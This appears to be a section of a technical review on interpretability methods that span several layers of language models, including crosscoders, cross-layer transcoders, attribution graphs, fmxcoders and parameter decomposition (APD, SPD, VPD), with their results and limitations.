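Most atoms' decoder vectors were longest at one layer and shorter before and after it. The length sometimes fell suddenly but often fell gradually, and many atoms kept substantial vectors in most or all layers. The vectors' directions were much more stable across layers than expected by chance, but they still drifted a good deal, including across layers where the vectors stayed long.

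Another experiment suggested that MLPs contribute to the drift. The researchers trained a crosscoder that read the residual stream just before an MLP and reconstructed both that activation and the MLP's output. Its atoms fell into three clear groups, for features present only before the MLP, only in its output, or in both. Features in the third group had one direction before the MLP and another in its output, and the two were only weakly similar on average. The MLP apparently preserves what many features represent but changes their direction. The output-only atoms looked like newly computed features. One was active on words such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs came from atoms for the individual words.

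A gradual rise over several layers is consistent with those layers computing a feature jointly, but Lindsey and colleagues caution that it is equally consistent with one layer creating the feature and the next amplifying it. A crosscoder can't distinguish these cases because it learns only from activations.

The full crosscoder also mixes causes with effects, since the code that rebuilds layer 3 depends partly on activations at layer 17. To avoid this, the researchers tried a variant in which each atom reads one layer and rebuilds that layer and all later ones. For the same amount of computation, it performed slightly better than the full crosscoder, but it needed three to four times as many atoms to perform as well. The variant was a step towards dictionaries for tracing how a network computes.

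### Tracing a circuit across layers

A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, so it can stand in for the MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each atom reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it by

aₗ = JumpReLU(xₗWₗ)

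ŷₗ = a₁D₁,ₗ + a₂D₂,ₗ + … + aₗDₗ,ₗ

where aₗ is the code at layer l, ŷₗ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP, and D₁,ₗ contains the directions that the atoms of layer 1 write into it. The largest version for an 18-layer model had 10 million atoms, with about 88 active per token, and left 11.5% of the MLP outputs unexplained. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million atoms, with about 235 active, and left 21.7%.

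When the researchers replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with the transcoder's predictions, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. On the other half, the transcoder's errors added up to a different prediction. The test left out the easiest tokens, because the researchers selected prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

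To study a particular prompt, they therefore correct the errors by adding back, at each layer and token, the difference between the MLP's real output and the predicted one. They also fix the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt, and each atom's contribution to another is the product of a coefficient and a weight. The researchers draw these contributions as an attribution graph, with arrows leading from the tokens through the active atoms to the output. The library announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) lets others make such graphs for open models.

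Each correction appears in the graph as an error node. It influences later atoms, but no arrows lead into it, so a path traced back to an error node stops there. In one test, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malicious code. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" shows most clearly the benefit of writing to several layers. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step chain consisting only of atoms for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with atoms at layer 1. In two example graphs of the same prompt, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

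Shorter paths also lose less influence to errors. In another example pair, the cross-layer transcoder accounted for 80% of the inputs to important nodes and the separate transcoders for 78%. But 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt in the cross-layer transcoder's graph, compared with only 37% in the other graph. Path length alone could explain much of this gap. If a path loses a fifth of its influence at each step, 60% remains after 2.3 steps and 44% after 3.7.

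### Steps that disappear from the graph

A short path is an advantage only if the network doesn't take the steps it skips. In the two-MLP example, an atom at the first layer can write 0.5 into each MLP's output, which is correct if the MLPs compute the feature jointly. If the second MLP instead amplifies what the first has written, the atom predicts both outputs equally well but gets the cause wrong. Removing the first MLP's half from the stream would make the real second MLP write nothing, but the atom would still write 0.5 into the second MLP's output.

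The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut. For cross-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues compute the penalty from the length of an atom's concatenated decoder vectors, which Lindsey and colleagues had decided against for crosscoders. When coefficients are small, one atom that writes vectors of length 1 to two layers adds about 1.4 to the penalty, while two atoms that each write one such vector to a single layer together add 2.

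In Ameisen and colleagues' graph with a separate transcoder for each layer, the Copenhagen atoms activate an atom for Denmark, and atoms for the city and the country then reinforce each other over several layers. Their cross-layer graph shows none of this. They acknowledge that if the model really works this way, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful to it.

They reply that merging the copies makes graphs much easier to read and avoids long chains, in which a single missing atom breaks the path. They also use the graphs as sources of hypotheses, which they test by changing atoms in the original model. The influence of one atom on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first atom from the model.

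Predicting the full effect of an intervention was harder. One layer after the intervention, the changes in activations in the original model and the corrected replacement model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancy grew over later layers, especially in the size of the effect, and larger dictionaries made it worse.

The interventions on particular circuits are also coarse. The researchers usually change several related atoms together and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. Within that range, they set the MLP outputs directly, so the MLPs can't respond to the change. This avoids counting an atom's effect twice, but it also hides any amplification inside the range. To check whether a skipped step is real, one would have to let the later MLPs respond.

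A second gap is that the graph takes the attention weights as given, so it shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to a particular token. In Haiku, the boundary heads compare the character count with the line width through their attention weights, so this kind of graph can't explain that comparison.

### How many layers does an atom depend on?

Lindsey and colleagues judged how widely an atom spreads from the lengths of its decoder vectors. Demou and colleagues argue that these lengths are misleading, because an atom can write to many layers while reading only one or two. They measure the spread by what they call coherence:

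coherence = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_L) / (largest of s₁, …, s_L)

With L layers, coherence is 1 if only one layer matters and L if all layers matter equally. For norm coherence, sₗ is the length of the decoder vector at layer l. For functional coherence, sₗ is the change in the atom's coefficient when layer l's activations are set to zero in the crosscoder's input.

Crosscoders with 16,384 atoms were trained on eight layers from the middle of GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Gemma 2 2B. Their norm coherence was above 7 out of a possible 8, but their functional coherence was only about 2.

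Part of the difference may come from their training objective, which limits the number of active atoms but doesn't penalize long decoder vectors. A penalty like the one Lindsey and colleagues used would discourage atoms from writing to layers where they don't help much.

Low functional coherence isn't always a fault, either. If a feature persists unchanged through eight layers, an atom can detect it at the layer where it is clearest and correctly rebuild it at all eight. Cross-layer transcoder atoms read only one layer by design. Standard crosscoders' atoms were worse than those of per-layer SAEs at detecting labelled concepts, which is stronger evidence against standard crosscoders. Atoms that relied on one or two layers also tended to respond to surface patterns such as digits, whereas atoms that drew on more layers responded to concepts such as US states.

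Demou and colleagues trace the problem to two causes and address each in their own version, the fmxcoder. In a standard crosscoder, nothing connects the encoder of one layer with that of the next. We can stack the encoders into a three-dimensional table E, with an entry for every coordinate j, atom i and layer l. The fmxcoder builds each entry from three small matrices:

E(j, i, l) = trace(Aⱼ Bᵢ Cₗ)

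The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. One matrix depends on the coordinate, one on the atom and one on the layer. All atoms share the layer matrices, so an atom can no longer have an unrelated set of weights at each layer. The decoder has the same form.

For GPT-2 Small, with 768 coordinates, the full table has about 100 million entries. If all the small matrices were 16 by 16, they would contain about 4.4 million numbers in total.

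This factorisation connects the layers but doesn't stop an atom from relying on just one. During training, the researchers therefore also set each layer's input to zero with probability p for each token, and the fmxcoder must still rebuild all the layers, including the zeroed ones. If p were 0.2, an atom that reads one layer would lose its input on 20% of tokens, while an atom that can find the feature in any of three layers would lose it completely on only 0.8%.

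Compared with standard crosscoders, fmxcoders raised the average F1 score for detecting concepts by 10 to 30 points, which put them above the per-layer SAEs. They also reduced the squared reconstruction error by 25% to 50% and roughly doubled functional coherence. As judged by a language model, they had 3 to 13 times as many atoms with a coherent meaning.

The doubled coherence is the least surprising of these results, since hiding layers trains for it almost directly. The gains in detection and reconstruction are more convincing, because one might expect fewer free parameters and incomplete inputs to make both worse. But masking rewards atoms that can detect the same information in several layers, and an atom may learn to do this for a feature that one layer wrote and later layers only carried forward. The fmxcoder is better at finding features that are visible in many layers, but these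 results don't show whether several layers computed them.

### Atoms that copy neurons

Another doubt about transcoders is whether they provide better units than neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, each covering a single MLP. These models have gated MLPs, in which a neuron's output can be positive or negative, so they treated the two signs as separate units. They called a transcoder atom a neuron feature if its read and write directions each had a cosine similarity of at least about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

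In the late layers of four Gemma 3 models, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, such copies made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary but accounted for 58% to 83% of all the times an atom was active. They were much rarer in early layers. In the last third of the layers, copies also made up around 40% or more of the nodes in attribution graphs.

The atoms that copied neurons were the most reproducible. In a transcoder with about 32,000 atoms, 94% of them had a close match in a second run with a different random start, compared with about 9% of the other atoms. With a million atoms, the figures were 91% and about 1%. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP. But by their own counts, the reproducible atoms in the largest dictionary that didn't copy neurons slightly outnumbered those that did.

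They also replaced the MLP with only its most active neurons on each token, plus a trained linear map. This reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than a transcoder did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original's. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on behaviour.

The transcoders did better than neurons on narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the unit that best detected the phrase and looked at the text that activated it most. That text contained the phrase in 76% of cases for transcoder atoms and almost never for neurons. An atom that copies a neuron is active only about a third as often as the neuron. Since neurons are easiest to interpret at their highest activations, copies may capture a clearer part of what the neuron does.

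The study didn't include cross-layer transcoders, so we can't assume that they contain as many copies of neurons. But the result matters for features that several layers compute together. A neuron writes only to the output of its own layer, so an atom for such a feature can't be a copy of one neuron. If cross-layer transcoders resemble the transcoders the study did include, that atom would be among those that rarely reappear in a second run.

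### Predicting the next layer's code

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning* takes a different approach from merging the copies of a feature, and trains neighbouring dictionaries so that their atoms correspond. The methods differ in what they read and what they learn to predict:

| Method | What the code reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | One layer | The activation at that layer |
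| Transcoder | The input of one MLP | The output of that MLP |
| Crosscoder | Several layers | The activations at all of them |
| Cross-layer transcoder | One layer | The outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones |
| Sparse-to-sparse | One layer | The sparse code at the next layer |

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train a dictionary for each layer in two phases. In the first phase, each dictionary learns to predict the next layer's activation with 64 active atoms. In the second, they train the dictionaries backwards from the output with only 32 active atoms. The last dictionary learns to reproduce the model's next-token probabilities. Each earlier dictionary again predicts the next layer's activation, and the next layer's encoder turns that prediction into a code. The earlier dictionary learns to make this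 code match the one the encoder gives for the real activation, while the next layer's dictionary stays fixed.

The researchers measure how well atoms in neighbouring layers correspond by multiplying one layer's decoder by the next layer's encoder, which gives the connection strength between every pair of atoms. They then calculate the share of each atom's total connection strength that comes from its five strongest connections. Across eight models of up to about 2 billion parameters, this share was higher with their method than with the others they tested, which included crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders.

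Kaneko and colleagues point out that their training partly optimises this measure, so they put more weight on interventions. They steered the models towards positive sentiment and truthful answers, and compared methods at steering strengths that changed the output probabilities by the same amount. They also found that removing the most active atoms changed the output most. Passing activations through the dictionaries at every layer introduces errors that build up, so they measured those errors separately from the effect of steering.

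The method keeps a separate atom at each layer, so a persistent feature still appears as a chain. But it shows the intermediate steps that a cross-layer transcoder can skip. It may also discard features that don't help predict the next code, and the researchers caution that we can't assume these features are irrelevant to the output.

### Curves that run through several layers

Each atom in these dictionaries still has only one coefficient. A crosscoder gives the atom a different direction at each layer, but together these form a single fixed direction in the layers' concatenated activations. Curved features therefore cause the same problems as in a single-layer SAE.

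Suppose the weekdays form a circle at each of two layers, and the second circle is a rotated copy of the first. The joined activations then also form a circle. Eight atoms with one active at a time leave an error of 5%, the same as at one layer. If the second layer instead stores twice the angle, as the MLPs do in the pizza method of modular addition, the joined curve bends more and the error rises to about 12%.

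The ten atoms that divided up Haiku's character count came from a crosscoder, so the tiling there persisted even with a code shared across layers. Ameisen and colleagues found something similar for addition. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of atoms responds when the last digits are 6 and 9, another responds when the sum is near 92, and later atoms combine the two. Ameisen and colleagues regard this as essentially a high-precision and a low-precision version of the clock method that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed for numbers on a helix. They say their atoms may not be the most compact description, and that some weaker, roughly periodic atoms might be artefacts of the underlying waves. But other atoms, such as those for sums that start with 9, don't fit a description in terms of waves.

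A crosscoder with blocks instead of single atoms could in principle represent a curve with one unit across several layers. Jerpelea and Ananthram have built such a block crosscoder, although they used it to compare two models and not two layers. For activations x_A and x_B from models A and B, the code is

z = keep the k longest blocks of (x_A E_A + x_B E_B)

and each model has its own decoder. As in other block-sparse featurizers, the coordinates inside an active block can take any values.

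This freedom causes a problem that ordinary crosscoders don't have. Suppose one feature exists only in model A and varies in a plane, while another exists only in model B and varies along a line. A block with three coordinates can store A's feature in the first two and B's feature in the third. A's decoder then uses only the first two coordinates and B's uses only the third, so the block rebuilds both features perfectly even if they are unrelated. An ordinary atom can't do this because both decoders multiply the same single coefficient. In tests on synthetic data with 64 shared features and 32 exclusive to each model, the block crosscoder often merged features in this way.

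The fix, taken from earlier work on ordinary crosscoders, is to divide the blocks in advance into a shared pool and one pool for each model, then set A's decoder to zero on B's blocks and B's decoder to zero on A's. Mergers then became much rarer. Features exclusive to one model are also difficult for crosscoders without blocks. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the atoms for these features tended to be active often and to respond to several unrelated things.

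On layer 10 of two vision models, the block crosscoder explained 71% of the variance in DINO and 66% in CLIP. Jerpelea and Ananthram then searched the crosscoder for the blocks learned by featurizers trained on each model alone. They found matches for 82% of DINO's blocks and 53% of CLIP's. Most of DINO's matches were in its own pool, while most of CLIP's were in the shared pool. Jerpelea and Ananthram don't know whether CLIP's features are largely a subset of DINO's or are harder to recover.

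The same kind of merger could happen across layers, with one block combining a feature found only in early layers and a feature found only in late ones. Fixed pools would be harder to define here, however. Two models need three pools, while eight layers would need 36 even if every feature occupied consecutive layers. Many of the atoms that Lindsey and colleagues found also faded gradually, with no clear first or last layer. When they restricted each atom to a window of neighbouring layers, no window size clearly gave the best trade-off between loss and computation.

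## Would it be better to decompose the weights than the activations?

Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders cover more of a network than a single-layer SAE does, but they still learn from activations, which also contain patterns from the data that the network may never use. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that decomposing one layer's activations in isolation is therefore likely to find features of the activations instead of features of the model. Features of the model are the units that make the network's computation simplest to describe.

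### Patterns the network may not use

Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated, but every pair (x, y) in its data lies on one complicated curve. The activations are transformed inputs, so they contain the curve too, although the network doesn't use it. The circle of weekdays may likewise reflect the data rather than anything the network uses, since word counts alone can produce it.

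Even if the network uses a curve, an SAE may divide it in the wrong places. In the post's hypothetical example, an SAE covers a curve with 500 atoms, while later layers use only 100 directions, packed closely on the stretches that matter most for their computation. The activations don't show which stretches those are.

Sparsity can also favour the wrong units. If a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, an SAE will learn four atoms and activate one at a time. But later layers may read colour and shape separately, which would take two active atoms. Sparsity can also favour single features over combinations. If three features are active in each of two groups, there are nine active pairs but only six active single features, so an SAE would learn the single features. In both cases, what the SAE learns doesn't depend on what the later layers read.

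The last problem is that computation leaves by-products. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x by adding the outputs of two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). An SAE trained on these neurons would find one atom for positive x and one for negative x, but the next layer reads only the sum. The post gives a larger example, in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions and each function uses ten neurons.

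Some readers replied that interventions can settle whether a network uses a feature. The post's authors answered that interventions give some evidence, but that a direction merely close to the one the network uses will also steer it. Another reader argued that "red square" and "red circle" together are as informative as "red". An author objected that the same argument would justify using individual neurons, which describe the activations with no error.

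A third reader doubted that reading more layers would help, since crosscoders cut curves into pieces too. The authors agreed that ordinary crosscoders and transcoders have similar problems. They also conceded that their argument isn't a proof, which is why the title says "may". The argument is strongest against curves known only from plots.

### Splitting the weights

The post suggests using the weights, which contain everything the network can compute. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all the weights as one long vector θ and split it into a sum of components:

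θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component has an entry for every weight in the network, though most entries may be zero. The components must add up to the original weights. On any input, the network should need as few components as possible to produce its output. Each component should also be simple, meaning that it involves few matrices and these have low rank. A rank-one matrix reads from and writes to only one direction each.

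Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may belong to neurons in several layers, but together they form one vector in the space of all weights. Removing that vector should change the output when the network needs the fact, but not otherwise.

The two MLPs that each write half of a feature show how this works. Let the residual stream have four coordinates, with two input properties, f and g, in the first two. Each MLP adds half of f to the third coordinate and half of g to the fourth, using one neuron for each property. The matrix through which each MLP reads the stream is then

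(1 0 0 0)

(0 1 0 0)

The component for f keeps the top row in both MLPs, along with the weights through which those two neurons write. Each MLP has two matrices, so there are four in all. We can compare three ways of dividing them when an input contains f but not g:

| Division of the weights | Components needed | Total rank of their matrices |
|---|---|---|
| One component per property | 1 | 4 |
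| One component per property in each MLP | 2 | 4 |
| The whole network as one component | 1 | 8 |

One component per property does best on both counts, so the criteria favour a component that spans both layers.

We can also use the weights to distinguish joint computation from amplification, which we can't do with the activations. Here the second MLP reads f from the first coordinate. If it amplified the first MLP's output, it would read the third coordinate instead, and the top row of its weights would be (0 0 1 0).

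### A circle as one component

Suppose a layer computes "two days later" by rotating the plane containing the weekdays. The matrix for this rotation, R, has rank two. A single component can contain all of R, and the network needs that component for every weekday.

Suppose the decomposition instead cut R into seven pieces, one for each day, as an SAE tiles a circle. If uⱼ is the unit vector for day j, the piece Ruⱼuⱼᵀ maps uⱼ to its rotated version, Ruⱼ, so on a Tuesday, Tuesday's piece alone gives the right output. But the seven pieces add up to 3.5R, not R. Scaling them by 2/7 corrects the sum, but Tuesday's piece then gives only 29% of the right output. The remaining trick is to keep the pieces at full strength and add an eighth component, −2.5R, which corrects the sum but is never marked as needed.

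This trick would pass a test that runs only the needed components and switches everything else off. We can block it by requiring the output to stay the same when the supposedly unneeded components are on, off or partly on, in any combination. The trick then fails because the output is 3.5 times too long when all seven pieces are on and the correction is off. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use this kind of argument in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* to explain why their method shouldn't split a mechanism that occupies a two-dimensional subspace.

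The result would be different if the next layer had seven detectors, one per day. Suppose each neuron computes ReLU(uⱼ · x − 0.7). On its own day, uⱼ · x is 1 and the neuron outputs 0.3, but on a neighbouring day uⱼ · x is only 0.62, so the neuron outputs zero. The network would need only one neuron's weights for each day, so the correct decomposition would have seven components. In principle, parameter decomposition could therefore distinguish a network that uses the angle from one that uses separate detectors.

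### From full components to rank-one pieces

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output for a given input. It then runs the network with only the most important components and trains them to reproduce the original output. A penalty on the components' singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its directions, encourages each component to have low rank.

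APD was tested on three toy networks with known mechanisms, and it recovered the mechanisms in all three with a small error. The first network stored more features than it had dimensions, the second computed more non-linear functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers.

APD was hard to extend. Each component needs as much memory as the whole network. Researchers also have to choose in advance how many components to keep active, and APD found the right mechanisms only within a very narrow range of settings. It also uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, and these often predict the effect of removing a component poorly.

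Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced SPD to address these problems. SPD splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents, and there can be more of them than the matrix's rank. For every subcomponent, a small network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can take any strength. Training requires the output to match the original and also pushes every g towards zero. If SPD wrongly marks a subcomponent as unneeded, the random changes damage the output.

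SPD recovered the mechanisms in all the APD toy networks and in two harder networks where APD had been too difficult to use. One of these was a deeper network with mechanisms spread across layers. SPD doesn't need a preset number of active components, but researchers still have to balance its losses. Each subcomponent also stays within one matrix, so a mechanism that spans layers appears as several subcomponents. A circle would need at least two, because its plane has two dimensions. Researchers must then group the subcomponents, which was easy in the toy networks because they already knew the correct grouping.

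### A small language model

Earlier work had applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 small. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a complete language model with a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Random changes may miss the most damaging combination of subcomponents, so VPD also searches for damaging combinations and trains against them.

The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token vectors. The researchers split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Storing these as rank-one matrices takes fewer than 150 million numbers, compared with about a trillion for full components of the kind APD uses. About 10,000 remained in use after training, and an average token needed 205.

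With all subcomponents on, the decomposed model's prediction loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the needed ones on, it was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training computation. VPD was also only partly robust to its own adversarial test. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence between the model's outputs and the original's was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, compared with 67 for a model with all its weight matrices set to zero. The researchers argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable.

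The result on splitting is the most relevant to curved features. The researchers trained decompositions with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number in regular use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, while for transcoders it grew roughly in line with dictionary size. If VPD tiled curves as SAEs do, we would expect a larger decomposition to use more subcomponents. But the experiment didn't look for curves, so we can't conclude from it that VPD represents a curve as a unit.

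VPD also found computation spread over several attention heads. One pair of subcomponents makes tokens attend to recent tokens. Removing one of the two sharply reduced this attention in every head that had attended strongly to recent tokens.

The best candidate for a cross-layer feature came from the prompt "<u,v>". By grouping subcomponents, the researchers found a component for left angle brackets with one part in layer 1's attention and two in layer 2's. Removing layer 1's attention output at "v" lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015, and removing layer 2's lowered it to 0.02. These tests removed everything the attention layers wrote at that position, so they don't isolate the component's effect. The layers also work partly in sequence, because layer 2's search for the opening bracket depends partly on layer 1's output.

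So parameter decomposition has recovered known cross-layer mechanisms in toy networks, but it hasn't recovered a cross-layer feature that researchers had independently established in a language model. In language models, it also hasn't been shown to recover a known feature manifold, such as the circle of weekdays or the curve of character counts.

### How far the case for weights goes

The most obvious objection to decomposing weights is that it may not scale to large models. The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Rank-one subcomponents make that more plausible, but results from a four-layer model are weak evidence about models with billions of parameters. Cross-layer transcoders had produced usable graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku a year earlier.

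What counts as "simple" is also debatable. A rank-one matrix can serve two unrelated purposes, one when the activation points along its reading direction and another when it points the opposite way, even though it seems as simple as a matrix can be. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, so they added a penalty on frequent use. A subcomponent that n tokens need gets a penalty of n log₂(1 + n). One subcomponent that 1,000 tokens need gets a penalty of 9,967, while two that 500 tokens each need get 8,969 in total. This favours separating the two purposes, but the researchers aren't confident that the penalty is the best choice.

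The decomposition also still depends on the data. In the example with f and g, if the two properties always occurred together, every input would need both, and merging them would satisfy the criteria better. In the discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one commenter expected similar trouble with circuits that the network uses on every token.

Another reader of the Apollo post objected that weights by themselves have no meaning. We can know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe, unless we know what A and B are. Parameter decomposition partly avoids this problem because it runs real text through the network and records where each component matters. In a test where a language model had to spot the odd one out among text examples, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoder atoms, once the researchers ignored very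 small importances.

Understanding how the subcomponents work together is harder. For "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents are enough to raise this to 0.895, and they suggest a simple explanation in which one path carries "female" and another detects the verb. But the probability falls below 0.0005 when an adversary can vary all the other subcomponents. A more robust explanation needed 150 subcomponents for this one word, and the researchers don't claim to understand all of it.

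Their graphs also reduce each interaction to a single number, which hides what happens at the non-linear steps. This matters for circular features, such as those used in the clock method of addition. A decomposition might isolate the weights that read two numbers and those that write their sum, but the graph would not show how the neurons between them multiply the sines and cosines.
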